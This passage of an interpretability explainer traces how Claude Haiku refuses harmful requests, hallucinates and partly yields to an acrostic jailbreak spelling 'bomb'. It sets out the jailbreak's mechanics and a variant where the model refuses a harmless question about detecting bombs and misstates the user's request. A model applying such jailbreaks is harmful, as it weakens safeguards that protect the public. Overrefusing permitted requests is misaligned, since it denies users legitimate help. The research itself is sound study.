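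Using "I" as a proxy for refusal avoids the main obstacle to studying toxic output, which was that no single token counts as the right answer. Refusal is also a broad behaviour, but training has made refusals begin in much the same way. The proxy depends on that consistency. "I" can also begin a helpful reply, such as "I'd be happy to", and a model that opened its refusals in many different ways would have no obvious token to trace. The graph also covers only the start of the refusal, so explaining why Haiku went on to give a particular reason would require further graphs.

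### The steps in the graph

The graph begins with features for individual words, including "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia". These lead to a group of features for the dangers of mixing bleach with ammonia or related household products such as vinegar. Other features respond to the prompt's format, in which a human makes a request and an assistant has to reply.

From there the graph runs through a chain of supernodes, which are groups of related features. Features for a harmful request from a human activate features for situations in which the assistant should refuse, and those activate features that promote "I" at the start of a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between these groups are fuzzy.

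The graph also contains features for an assistant warning a user, but the assistant and refusal features inhibit them. A warning would have been a reasonable answer to this request. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that post-training pushed Haiku so strongly towards its stock apology that the apology now suppresses the warning.

"Bleach" and "ammonia" appear at different positions in the prompt, so attention heads must bring information about them together before any feature can respond to the combination. The attribution graph does not explain this step of the inference, because the method holds attention patterns fixed.

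### Removing one group at a time

To test the graph, the researchers strongly suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model, Haiku, and let it write its most likely reply. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports a different outcome for each group.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for the dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia, the refusal chain and the warning features both weakened, and Haiku wrote the advertisement. It eventually added a warning, which they attribute to the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in Haiku's own reply, where they had not suppressed anything.

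Suppressing the harmful-request features prevented the immediate refusal but left the features for the specific danger active. Haiku's reply then read more like a public safety announcement than an advertisement.

Suppressing the features for the human/assistant format also prevented the usual refusal. Haiku opened with a warning instead, because the assistant and refusal features no longer inhibited the warning features.

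The differences between these replies are better evidence than any one of them. An intervention this strong could stop a refusal by damaging the model, but damage alone would not explain why one change yields an advertisement and another a safety notice. The reply that opened with a warning is especially useful because it tests whether the graph has the sign of a connection right, and the influence scores do not include sign. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed their labels and groupings before they measured any effects, and they give most weight to changes in the written output.

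Still, the evidence is one reply per intervention, to one wording of one request. The tests support the claim that Haiku drew on features for a specific danger when it refused this prompt, and that these features are distinct from those for harmful requests in general.

### Connections that do not depend on the prompt

The bleach graph cannot show whether the same harmful-request features take part when someone asks for help with blackmail. The features' label suggests that they do, but the label is based on snippets of other text that activate them, and the graph adds no evidence for it. Lindsey and colleagues used global weights to look beyond the single prompt.

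Ameisen and colleagues derive these from the part of an edge that stays the same on every prompt. For a source feature i and a later feature j, this part is called the virtual weight. It is the earlier formula for a connection's weight with the attention routes left out:

V(i→j) = (Σ_ℓ d_{i,ℓ})ᵀ e_j

As before, d_{i,ℓ} is the vector feature i writes at layer ℓ, and e_j is the encoder vector of feature j. In the invented example, the virtual weight is the 0.6 for the path along the residual stream.

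Virtual weights on their own contain a lot of interference. Millions of features read from and write to the same residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection. Two features that are never active together can have a large virtual weight between them, but it never affects the model's behaviour. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model, many connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

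Their correction uses data on which features are active at the same time. The simplest version, expected residual attribution, multiplies the virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting only tokens on which the target is active:

ERA(i→j) = E[1(a_j > 0) · a_i] · V(i→j)

The symbol E stands for an average over many tokens of text, and 1(a_j > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. But weak activations are often polysemantic, so Ameisen and colleagues preferred to give more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. The result is the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

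TWERA(i→j) = (E[a_j · a_i] / E[a_j]) · V(i→j)

Suppose that on three tokens the target's activations are 0, 1 and 3, and the source's are 5, 2 and 4. The fraction is then (0 × 5 + 1 × 2 + 3 × 4) / (0 + 1 + 3) = 3.5. With a virtual weight of 0.6, TWERA is 2.1. Another source might have a virtual weight of 3.0 but be active only on the first token, where the target is inactive. The correction then gives it a TWERA of zero, as intended.

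A weakness of this calculation is that a large activation can make up for a tiny virtual weight. A source with a virtual weight of only 0.05 scores 2.0 if its activation is 40 on the last two tokens, almost as much as the source with a weight of 0.6. Ameisen and colleagues found many tiny virtual weights with strong TWERA values, and they conclude that the measure not only removes interference but also substantially changes which connections look important.

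TWERA also underestimates inhibition. If one feature reliably suppresses another, the two are seldom active together, so their connection scores close to zero. In the bleach case, this would tend to hide the suppression of the warning features that the single-prompt graph showed. TWERA also leaves out attention, so it can miss links between token positions. This matters for refusals because Haiku's harmful-request features are often active on the line breaks after the user's message, some distance from the words that describe the harm.

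### What feeds the harmful-request features

Lindsey and colleagues started from one general harmful-request feature and followed its strongest TWERA connections backwards. They often reached features for particular harms, such as assassination, criminals and blackmail, which were not specific to conversations between a human and an assistant. When they followed the connections forwards, they reached refusal features in later layers.

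*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a short research project, made a similar search in open chat models. It started from a "refusal direction", a direction in the residual stream that earlier work had linked to refusal, and calculated its gradient with respect to activations in early layers. The search found interpretable features that affect refusal and fit the content of the prompt. Because the gradient depends on the prompt, these are the features that matter for one request, whereas TWERA lists features that tend to matter across a large body of text.

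Neither search establishes how often a feature contributes to real refusals. To investigate this, Lindsey and colleagues took 200 varied prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. They computed an attribution graph for each prompt and ranked the features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and they were also strongly connected to one another in the global weights.

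This check requires a dataset and an average, which single-prompt graphs were meant to avoid. But the dataset is much less constrained than one for task-level circuit analysis. The prompts don't need corrupted partners or a common template, and they can concern entirely different harms.

Averaging over prompts can hide features that matter on only one of them. Suppose the features for mixing bleach and ammonia have an influence of 0.2 on the bleach prompt and none on 199 others, for an average of 0.001. A feature with an influence of 0.02 on every prompt would score twenty times as high. Ranking features by average influence therefore picks out what refusals have in common and discards the inference that made this one interesting. It can also favour features that are influential in any reply by an assistant, unless the researcher compares the harmful prompts with harmless ones.

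In *CRaFT*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) ranked features in a similar way across 100 graphs of Google's Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters). They found that a feature's influence was a better guide to whether it controls refusal than its activation strength.

Lindsey and colleagues also compared what the several dozen Haiku features write into the model, and found that the features grouped weakly by meaning. This suggests something more complicated than a single yes-or-no test for harm, in line with other work on the geometry of refusal directions. They leave open whether the whole circuit is shaped like a funnel, with many detectors for specific harms feeding a few general ones, and how narrow it becomes before the model refuses. They found global circuits harder to interpret than graphs of single prompts.

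### How fine-tuning might assemble a refusal

Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize from these results that a model acquires separate concepts for many kinds of harm during pretraining, when it learns to predict ordinary text. In their account, fine-tuning then connects those concepts to general harmful-request features, which trigger a refusal.

Their main evidence is that the influential features fall into two groups that are active on different kinds of text. Features for specific harms, such as backdoors in the context of hacking, are active mostly on text like that used in pretraining. More general features for harmful requests are active mostly in conversations where a human asks an assistant for something inappropriate. The specific features provide positive input to the general ones, as the hypothesis predicts.

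They also found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining data, where a dictionary is the set of features that a transcoder or similar network learns. This fits the hypothesis but is weaker support than it may seem. Pretraining text contains few examples of an assistant refusing a user, so a dictionary trained on it would probably lack refusal features whether or not Haiku had them.

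None of this evidence compares Haiku before and after fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues call the results "suggestive" when presenting them, but their discussion at the end of the paper is bolder. It describes harmful requests as a new abstraction that the model formed through fine-tuning from concepts it learned in pretraining.

### Evidence from open models

Researchers can make the missing comparison in open models, because developers often publish the base model (the version before fine-tuning) alongside the chat model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares the base and chat versions of two Llama 3 models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters. It identifies a localised part of the difference between the base and chat weights that is responsible for refusal but not for general capabilities. So fine-tuning gave these models something that refusal needs, but the result does not show whether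 it was a set of connections between existing concepts of harm.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites earlier findings that base models already refuse some harmful requests. Its own experiments compared refusal directions from base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 models. Post-training changed the direction, and the base model's direction was of limited use for steering the fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning therefore seems to rework an existing weak tendency to refuse, as well as building on concepts of harm.

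*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) also supports the separation between detecting harm and refusing. In the middle layers of a multilingual model, it finds a signal for harm with nearly the same direction in English and several Indian languages. The change in activations that accompanies a refusal grows towards the late layers and is almost perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10. This resembles the order of the groups in Haiku's graph. Removing the harmful-request features in Haiku stopped the immediate refusal, which is evidence that the refusal needs them. But when the harm direction was added at a middle layer of the multilingual model, the effect died out before it reached the output, so a signal for harm may not be enough to produce a refusal.

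Refusal may also use only a small part of what a model represents about harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested this in the open model OLMo-3 by transferring dimensions related to morality between paired prompts. As the number of dimensions rose from 1 to 16, the effect on the model's moral judgements rose from 0.05 to 0.66, while the effect on refusal levelled off at about 0.27 after three dimensions. But OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests when the harm lay in the user's intent, so a model with stricter training might use more of what it represents.

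How a model computes a refusal also depends on its training method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to refuse in three ways: on example responses, on chains of reasoning that justify a safety decision, and on preferences between responses. Training on reasoning produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models. The structure in Haiku could therefore be due in large part to Anthropic's training method, and another company's model might refuse the same advertisement through a different computation.

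None of these studies traces a refusal from specific harms through general harmful-request features in both a base model and its chat version. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) would help with this. It provides transcoders for the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 models, including cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The team started the chat transcoders from the base ones and trained them further on conversations, which makes the two easier to compare. They did this partly because earlier work had found that most features carry over without being relearned. This is what one would expect if fine-tuning mainly reconnects existing concepts, but the finding is not specific to refusal. A researcher could now check whether a feature for blackmail, for example, already feeds a general harmful-request feature in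 the base model, or does so only after fine-tuning.

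## A jailbreak that spells out a forbidden word

Haiku refused the bleach advertisement from its first token. Lindsey and colleagues also traced a jailbreak that only partly works on the same model. The prompt contains four unrelated words whose initials spell "bomb", with instructions to put the initials together and explain how to make one. Haiku answers "BOMB", writes a sentence that begins "To make a bomb," and names a few ingredients, then starts a new sentence with "However" and declines to give detailed instructions.

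An attribution graph explains one token, so the researchers had to trace this reply at several points. They wanted to know why Haiku did not refuse immediately, why it still did not refuse after writing "BOMB", and what changed when it began a new sentence. They expected other jailbreaks to work through different mechanisms.

### The direct request

For comparison, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku outright how to make a bomb. It refused, and they traced back from the "I" that opened the refusal, as they had with the bleach prompt.

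In this graph, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and other weapons. These combine with the word "make" to activate "make a bomb" features, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. The dangerous-weapons request features and features for a conversation between a human and an assistant together activate the harmful-request and refusal features that promote "I".

The "make a bomb" step mattered most for explaining the jailbreak. Haiku will answer some questions about bombs, such as how to detect one, so the topic alone should not be enough to trigger a refusal.

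### Four letters but no concept

The graph for "BOMB", Haiku's first token in the jailbreak, shows only spelling. Features for the first of the four words combine with features for taking a first letter to promote outputs that start with "b". Parallel paths promote an "o" in second place, an "m" in third and a "b" at the end. Some features in the published diagram cover two letters, such as "bo" or "om", but none represents the word's meaning. The separate paths add up at the output, much as they did when the smaller model completed "DAG". According to Lindsey and colleagues, Haiku therefore had no opportunity to recognise a harmful request at this stage.

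Unexpectedly, the features for the final "b" make no positive contribution to "BOMB". Haiku almost always gets the first three letters right, but about 10% of the time it produces something like "BOMBO" or "BOMH". These errors make more sense if Haiku is assembling letters than if it has already formed the concept and is only writing it down.

This is useful support, because a concept's absence from a graph is weak evidence by itself. A faint representation of "bomb" could be hidden in the error nodes. The interventions the paper describes for this jailbreak all concern later points in the reply.

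### Copying, grammar and the chance of refusing

Once "BOMB" is part of the text, Haiku no longer has to decode anything, and its features for bombs and explosives are active. But in the graph for the next word, "To", these features do not lead to a refusal. "To" comes mainly from features for a request for instructions, which activate features that promote the opening of a set of instructions or a recipe. The graphs for the next four tokens, "make", "a", "bomb" and a comma, also have no strong path towards refusal. These tokens come mostly from copying and from grammatical patterns, such as "To" followed by a verb, "a" and a noun.

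By the comma, Haiku has restated the request in its own words. The "make a bomb" features from the direct request are active on the word "bomb" in the reply, at roughly 80% of their earlier level. At this point the graph has paths to two possible next tokens, "mix", which continues the instructions, and "I", which begins a refusal.

Lindsey and colleagues give figures for how likely Haiku was to refuse at successive points.

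| Point in the reply | Chance of turning to a refusal |
| --- | --- |
| After "BOMB" | Negligible |
| After "To make a bomb," | About 5% |
| After "mix" | About 30% |
| After the first ingredient, until the clause or sentence ends | Below 1% at the points they checked |
| After the full stop | "However" 59%, "But" 12%, "I" 12% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The figure for "mix" is the share of continuations that evaded the request, for instance by mentioning "certain chemicals" without naming them, whereas the last row gives next-token probabilities. Still, the chance of refusing clearly does not rise steadily as the harm becomes more obvious. It rises, falls almost to zero in the middle of the list, and rises again when the sentence ends.

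The researchers consider this broadly consistent with the idea that Haiku's tendency to write coherent sentences can hold back a refusal. The figures fit that idea but do not test it, because the next ingredient in a half-written bread recipe would also be close to certain, with no refusal to hold back. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, states the idea more firmly, describing a tension between grammatical coherence and safety mechanisms in which features push Haiku to finish a sentence even after it has detected that it should refuse.

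The numbers also apply only to this exact wording. When the researchers replaced one of the four words with another that has the same initial, Haiku became very likely to refuse at the comma, up from about 5% with the original prompt. The graphs do not show why changing one word makes so much difference.

### Activating the missing feature

The graphs could not show why the word "BOMB" did not set off a refusal by itself, because they contain only active features and the relevant ones were mostly inactive. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compared the activity of individual features on the "BOMB" token with their activity on the direct request. Two features that might relate to harmful requests or refusals were active on the token, but only at about 30% and 10% of their maximum on the direct request. A few others were active earlier in the prompt, but were either much weaker or less specific.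 The "make a bomb" features became active only later, on Haiku's own phrase "To make a bomb".

This comparison led them to hypothesise that Haiku had features for a bomb and for a request for instructions, but that its attention heads had not combined them. Haiku would then have had no representation of a request to *make* a bomb until its own reply put the words side by side.

To test this, Lindsey and colleagues activated one "make a bomb" feature on the "BOMB" token, at 10 times the level it later reached in the reply. Harmful-request features rose from 3% to 70% of their level in the direct request. The most likely next token changed from "To" (87% probability) to "I" (85%), and Haiku refused immediately.

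They then tried features that respond to the word "bomb" more generally. No strength they tried made refusal the most likely outcome. The best result with these features was a 6% chance of an immediate refusal, when the feature was turned up 50-fold. Harmful-request features reached only 22%. In the sample reply from that experiment, Haiku wrote "To make a bomb," and then refused before naming any ingredient.

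The contrast is good evidence that the two kinds of feature have different effects, and that strongly activating a bomb-related feature is not always enough to produce a refusal. It is less clear that the missing feature explains the delay, because the intervention used 10 times the feature's later activation. After the comma, when the "make a bomb" features were active at close to their normal level, the model refused only about 5% of the time, although by then it had already started a sentence of instructions. The intervention produced a refusal only when the researchers let the attention patterns change in response, so part of the route from the feature to the refusal must run through attention, which the graph holds fixed.

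### The new sentence

The graph for "However" suggests that Haiku was ready to refuse but needed a sentence boundary to begin. Harmful-request features, which now receive input from the "make a bomb" features, combine with "new sentence" features, which are active on tokens such as full stops, to activate features for words like "but" and "however". A separate cluster of refusal features works against "However" and promotes "I", the more direct way to refuse.

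Lindsey and colleagues tested this by setting the "new sentence" features to zero in two versions of the experiment. In the first, they kept the attention patterns as they had been on the unaltered text, as is usual. The probability of "However" fell from 59% to 7%, that of "I" rose from 12% to 81%, and Haiku refused directly. This matches the graph's prediction that without the features that favour "However", the cluster that favours "I" has the stronger effect.

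In the second version, they let the attention patterns change. Haiku did not refuse at all and continued the instructions. Its most likely next token was "then", with a probability of 98%.

The same change made the refusal blunter in one version and removed it in the other. The second version is closer to how Haiku normally runs, because attention in the unmodified model always responds to the features beneath it. The graph was right about a minor point, which of two ways a refusal opens, but it did not show the larger role of the "new sentence" features, which affect whether a refusal begins. If the researchers had run only the usual test, they would have confirmed the graph and drawn the wrong conclusion about what those features do. They say that the key mechanism does not appear in their graphs. Anthropic's summary for general readers omits this result.

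The second version may have a fairly simple explanation. "Then" is an odd word after a full stop, which suggests that Haiku continued as if the previous sentence had not ended. If the "new sentence" features mark where a sentence begins for later attention heads, removing them would make Haiku act as if it were still in the middle of the list, where it hardly ever refused. That would agree with the account based on grammar, but nobody could see this in the graph.

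In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe a later method that can trace some of what is missing. It splits the attention score between two positions into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. They applied it to Haiku on prompts such as multiple-choice questions, but not on the jailbreak, so two of the jailbreak's steps remain untraced: the failure to connect "bomb" with "make", and the effect of the full stop on the refusal.

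### The work behind one explanation

The published account of this reply uses nine graphs. One is for the direct request, and the other eight are for "BOMB", "To", "make", "a", "bomb", the comma's position in the sentence, the choice between "mix" and "I", and the choice between "However" and "I". Each graph needs its own labels and supernodes. Anthropic estimated at the time that understanding the circuits on a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

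The researchers needed more than the graphs to explain this jailbreak. They formed the hypothesis that Haiku had failed to connect "bomb" with "make" by comparing feature activations across two prompts, and they supported it mainly with steering experiments at a range of strengths. They understood the role of the new sentence only after running one intervention under two conditions. They also sampled continuations at successive points and tried other wordings of the prompt.

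Comparing the jailbreak with a direct request resembles task-level circuit analysis in some ways, since that method also compares a normal prompt with another one. But the two prompts did not have to match in length or layout, because the researchers compared the activity of named features and did not copy activations from one run into the other. They also did not need to score the whole reply. When a model starts to comply and then backs out, there is no single right answer to score, and the behaviour would be hard to turn into a task with matched prompts. The researchers used the graphs to study it as a series of narrow questions about the next token, and relied on their own judgement to combine the answers into one account.

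### A disguise that made refusals more likely

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025), a collection of preliminary results, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey describe a second disguised request that does not fit this explanation. It spells the word as separate letters, "B O M B", and asks Haiku to put them together and explain how to make one. Haiku refuses. Chen and Lindsey had meant to use this prompt as a closer baseline for the jailbreak because they assumed it lay somewhere between the jailbreak and the direct request.

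Chen and Lindsey traced back from the "I" of the refusal. This time the letters do lead to features for bombs and weapons, which lead to harmful-request features. However, the researchers found no features specific to making a bomb, and the word "make" had only a weak effect, on one early harmful-request feature. According to the earlier explanation, Haiku should not refuse until it represents a request to *make* a bomb, but here it refused without any visible sign of that representation.

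One "bomb" feature promotes several of the harmful-request features, but its activity alone does not explain the refusal. It is more active when a user asks in plain words how to detect a bomb, and Haiku answers that question. When the researchers traced the early harmful-request features further back, they found mostly error nodes, so they could not determine from the graph why Haiku refused.

If "make" hardly matters, Haiku should still refuse when "detect" replaces it, even though the request becomes harmless. It did refuse, and its reply wrongly implied that the user had asked about creating a weapon. The examples from the two publications form a small grid.

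| How the prompt gives the word | Asked how to make one | Asked how to detect one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In plain text | Refuses | Answers |
| As the initials of four words | Starts to comply, then refuses | Answers |
| As spaced letters | Refuses | Refuses |

The spaced letters had therefore made Haiku *more* inclined to refuse than the plain word did. Chen and Lindsey confirmed this by sampling replies, without looking inside the model. They could have done this from the start, but a refusal of the harmful version looks the same whatever its cause, and the weak link from "make" led them to try the harmless one. The grid is also close to what a task-level study would have started with. Replacing "make" with "detect" changes only one word but also changes the correct behaviour, so it gives a good corrupted prompt, but the researchers thought of it only after seeing a graph.

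The researchers made another graph to find out why Haiku mentioned "creating" weapons to someone who had asked about detecting them. The graph traces the word to the concept of a bomb combined with features for an assistant that is refusing. Once the reply has opened with "I do not provide", Haiku has to name something bad that it won't do, and making bombs is a plausible candidate. Interventions supported this explanation. When the researchers strongly suppressed the features that promote "bomb", the features for "making" fell to 1% of their original activity, and Haiku instead declined to help with identifying or detecting particular people or groups. When they suppressed the refusing-assistant features, the continuation became "bomb detection", which is what the user had asked about. Haiku's tendency to finish a sentence it had started prolonged the refusal in this case, although the same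 tendency had apparently delayed the refusal in the jailbreak.

The cause of the refusal remains unknown. Chen and Lindsey speculate that spaced letters resemble jailbreaks that Haiku learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature for obscured text that would support this. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that open models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B refused nearly all requests, harmful or harmless, in two encodings they could not read. Haiku's refusal is stranger because its graph shows that it did put the letters together. In both cases, a researcher who tested only harmful requests would have concluded that the model had detected harm.

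### Labels drawn from narrow examples

The finding that "make a bomb" features played no part in this refusal depends on correct labels, and the published material could easily have led someone to the opposite conclusion. For a few features in the new graph, nearly all the public text snippets in the interface were about making bombs. Anthropic explains that Chen and Lindsey had labelled the features from a different, internal set of texts, because the public set was too narrow and its snippets were misleading.

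To demonstrate this, they wrote more varied prompts and measured each feature's activation as a percentage of its highest value in the public snippets. One feature from the "bomb" group reached 89% on "How to make a bomb", 113% on a question about the slang meaning of "bomb", 112% on a request for a meme about the bomb emoji, and 90% on a line of code defining a class called "Bomb". The feature responds to the word in almost any setting, and the public snippets did not include enough of those settings to show this.

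A harmful-request feature was harder to interpret. It reached 79% when a user asked how to make a bomb and 78% when a user asked what is in *The Anarchist Cookbook*, which is known for its instructions on making explosives. It also responded to a question about chemical weapons and to a general phrase about harmful content.

A reader who relied on the public snippets would have labelled both features "make a bomb" and concluded that the spaced letters trigger the same mechanism as the direct request. The graph would have had the same nodes and edges, but the reader would have taken it as support for the original explanation and had no reason to try the word "detect". An intervention might not have exposed the mistake either, because suppressing a general "bomb" feature could well weaken the refusal, as the reader would also expect from suppressing a "make a bomb" feature.

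Researchers have known of this problem since at least 2021. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. A single neuron's top sentences suggested a different meaning in each of three datasets. The paper attributes this partly to common text datasets covering only narrow slices of the sentences people could write.

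Researchers tracing the steps missing from the jailbreak graphs could misread attention heads in the same way. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined heads in Haiku on a broad range of text and found that their behaviour rarely matched what a narrow task had suggested. One head, which earlier work had studied for its role in measuring the width of a line of text, also connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and joins the pieces of long words. If a head seemed to link "bomb" with "make" on these prompts, researchers would need to check it on a similarly broad range of text before naming it after that job.

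## Hallucination and the default "can't answer" response

Haiku also apologises when a request is harmless but it lacks the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked it which sport Michael Batkin (a fictitious name) plays, and it replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. When they gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the human/assistant format, it continued with "Pickleball".

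Pretraining rewards guesses like this one, because in ordinary text a sentence that begins this way nearly always names a sport. Fine-tuning then has to teach the assistant not to guess. Lindsey and colleagues therefore looked for a circuit that prevents hallucination, and treated at least some hallucinations as failures of that circuit.

### An unknown name and a famous one

The Batkin graph, like the graphs of harmful requests, starts from the "I" of the apology. It contains two competing paths. In one, features for sports activate features that promote the name of a sport. In the other, which has the larger effect, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. In other text, the "can't answer" features are active where an assistant corrects the premise of a question or says that it has too little information.

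The "can't answer" features get part of their input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a human and an assistant, so Lindsey and colleagues infer that "can't answer" is on by default. More input comes from "unknown name" features. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" activate these, as does a general feature for first names. Any name would supply this kind of input, so the researchers suggest that "unknown name" is also on by default whenever a name appears.

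If "can't answer" is Haiku's default response, something must switch it off before Haiku can answer anything. When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball", and its "can't answer" features were inactive or weaker. Features for Jordan inhibited them and also activated a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features too. This group is active when a user asks about something Haiku is likely to know.

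Suppose, using invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature receives +2 from the conversation features and is active only if its total input exceeds 1.5. For Batkin, the "unknown name" features add 3, so the total is 5 and the feature is active. For Jordan, the "unknown name" features add nothing and the "known answer" features contribute −6, so the total is −4 and the feature is off.

Two parts of this account have less support than the rest. The first is that Haiku detects unfamiliar names. The "unknown name" features are active on surnames in general, and Lindsey and colleagues labelled them based on their role in the graphs, so the graphs are not independent evidence of this detection. The second is that "can't answer" is the default, which is a claim about every conversation. The Batkin graph shows that the conversation features contribute to "can't answer", but not that they would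 be enough to activate it if the question contained no name.

### Why a graph leaves out a suppressed feature

An attribution graph normally has nodes only for active features. In the invented example, the −6 edge is the reason Haiku does not apologise to someone who asks about Jordan. But a graph traced back from "Basketball" would leave out both that edge and the feature it leads to, because a feature below its threshold contributes nothing to later nodes. A reader would see a path from Jordan to basketball and could reasonably conclude that nothing else was involved.

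The jailbreak graphs had a similar gap after "BOMB". There the likely cause was a lack of excitation, and here it is inhibition, but both look the same in a graph of active features.

Comparing the two prompts showed the researchers which inactive features to examine. The "can't answer" features were active on the Batkin prompt, so the researchers could look for them on the Jordan prompt and trace what was inhibiting them. Adding every inactive feature to the graph is impractical because there are millions, and global weights are not much help because TWERA underestimates inhibition.

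A drawback of comparing two prompts is that someone has to choose the second, and that choice depends on a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model's response depended on recognising the name, so they changed the name. Had they paired the Jordan question with an unanswerable question about Jordan, such as what he ate on a particular Tuesday, they might have found different suppressed features and explained the behaviour differently. Attribution graphs are attractive partly because researchers can explore them without deciding beforehand what to look for, and using a contrasting pair gives up some of that freedom. Later studies use the same method with pairs of benign and attacking prompts.

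As with corrupted prompts, the two prompts in a pair may differ in unintended ways. Haiku's tokenizer splits "Batkin" into two tokens, "Bat" and "kin", so an "unknown name" feature might be responding partly to the split. Comparing these two names cannot separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of unusual spelling.

It might be possible to search without a hypothesis by suppressing each active feature in turn and recording which inactive features become active. This would find features that a single inhibitor keeps off, but would miss a feature with two inhibitors that can each keep it off alone.

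### Interventions in both directions

If the proposed circuit is correct, researchers should be able to make Haiku guess about Batkin and refuse to answer about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing one group of features at a time in the original model. The multipliers in the table are the strengths they applied, and a negative multiplier means they pushed the features below zero.

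| Group changed | Batkin prompt | Jordan prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Refusal, 99.7% | "Basketball", 99.9% |
| "Can't answer" | −10×: "Chess", 39% | +20×: refusal, 54%; "Basketball", 34% |
| "Known answer" | +5×: "Chess", 51%; refusal, 9% | −20×: words such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified" |
| "Unknown name" | −20×: "Chess", 88% | +20×: "Basketball", 99% |

The Batkin results are all in the predicted direction. Haiku stopped refusing and named a sport, as one would expect if the path that promotes sports had been present all along but was outweighed by the apology. Suppressing the "unknown name" group also reduced the "can't answer" features to 7% of their original activity, which supports the connection between the two.

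The Jordan results are less clear-cut. Boosting "can't answer" made a refusal only somewhat more likely than not. Suppressing "known answer" produced hedging words instead of the usual apology, and the continuations also included "Playoffs". The intervention in the last row failed: with the "unknown name" features at 20 times their activity, Haiku still answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features reached just 8% of their level on the Batkin prompt. The researchers found no intervention strength that caused a refusal before the model broke down.

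This result fits poorly with the circuit as drawn. In the invented example, activating the "unknown name" features strongly enough would outweigh the −6 and turn "can't answer" on. In Haiku it did not, even though removing the same features on the Batkin prompt turned "can't answer" almost completely off. The connection may work only together with something else that an unfamiliar name triggers, or such a large change may take Haiku outside the range in which a graph computed for one prompt is reliable. The published experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

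The intervention strengths are a separate problem. If the "can't answer" features were the whole cause of the apology, setting them to zero should remove it, with no need to push them to −10 times their activity. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the strengths they needed were high compared with the features' normal activity, and conclude that they have captured only part of the mechanism. They connect this to mechanistic faithfulness.

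### A familiar name without the right answer

The researchers had caused all the hallucinations described so far. To study a natural one, they asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher known for his work on deep learning. Haiku answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in the right field that Karpathy did not write. This was a sensible guess once Haiku had started to answer, but the researchers wanted to know why it had started.

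For contrast, they asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors. Haiku responded with an apology. The graph resembled the one for Batkin, with "can't answer" features active and no "known answer" features active. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features at 5 times their normal strength, Haiku responded that Batson had written several papers but declined to give a title. At 15 times, it described him as an American author and credited him with "The Batson Principle", a work on business ethics.

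Although Haiku could not reliably name one of Karpathy's papers, Lindsey and colleagues found that several "known answer" features were active on the Karpathy prompt and inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. Strongly suppressing the "known answer" features made both of the other groups more active, and Haiku eventually refused to answer. On this account, the hallucination occurs because a familiar name can activate features that inhibit the default refusal, even when Haiku cannot reliably answer the question.

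The intervention shows that these features can determine whether Haiku answers, but their measured activity makes it doubtful that they normally do. On the Karpathy prompt, the "known answer" group was at no more than 16% of its level on the Jordan prompt. It was higher on the Batkin prompt, at 28%, yet Haiku refused. The group's activity therefore cannot explain the difference by itself. One explanation is that a familiar name has already removed the input from "unknown name", so a little inhibition from the "known answer" group is enough. In the invented example, −1 would lower Karpathy's total from 2 to 1, below the threshold of 1.5, while Batkin's total would still be 4. This is consistent with the proposed circuit, but it gives the "unknown name" features a larger role than the word "misfire" suggests.

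It is also unclear whether Haiku lacked the answer. In one of the replies printed with these experiments, Haiku first credits Karpathy with the ImageNet paper, then takes this back and names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions" (2015), which he did co-write. Since Haiku gave a correct title two sentences later, its initial mistake may have been in choosing between titles. The "can't answer" circuit affects whether Haiku attempts an answer, but neither that circuit nor a graph of the first token can explain which title follows.

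### The same distinction across many entities

Months before the Haiku study, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found features for known and unknown entities in Google's 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They used a set of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata rather than tracing single prompts, and tested whether the model could complete sentences about each one's attributes. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.

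They then ran sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at the last token of each name, and gave every feature a separation score:

s_known = f_known − f_unknown

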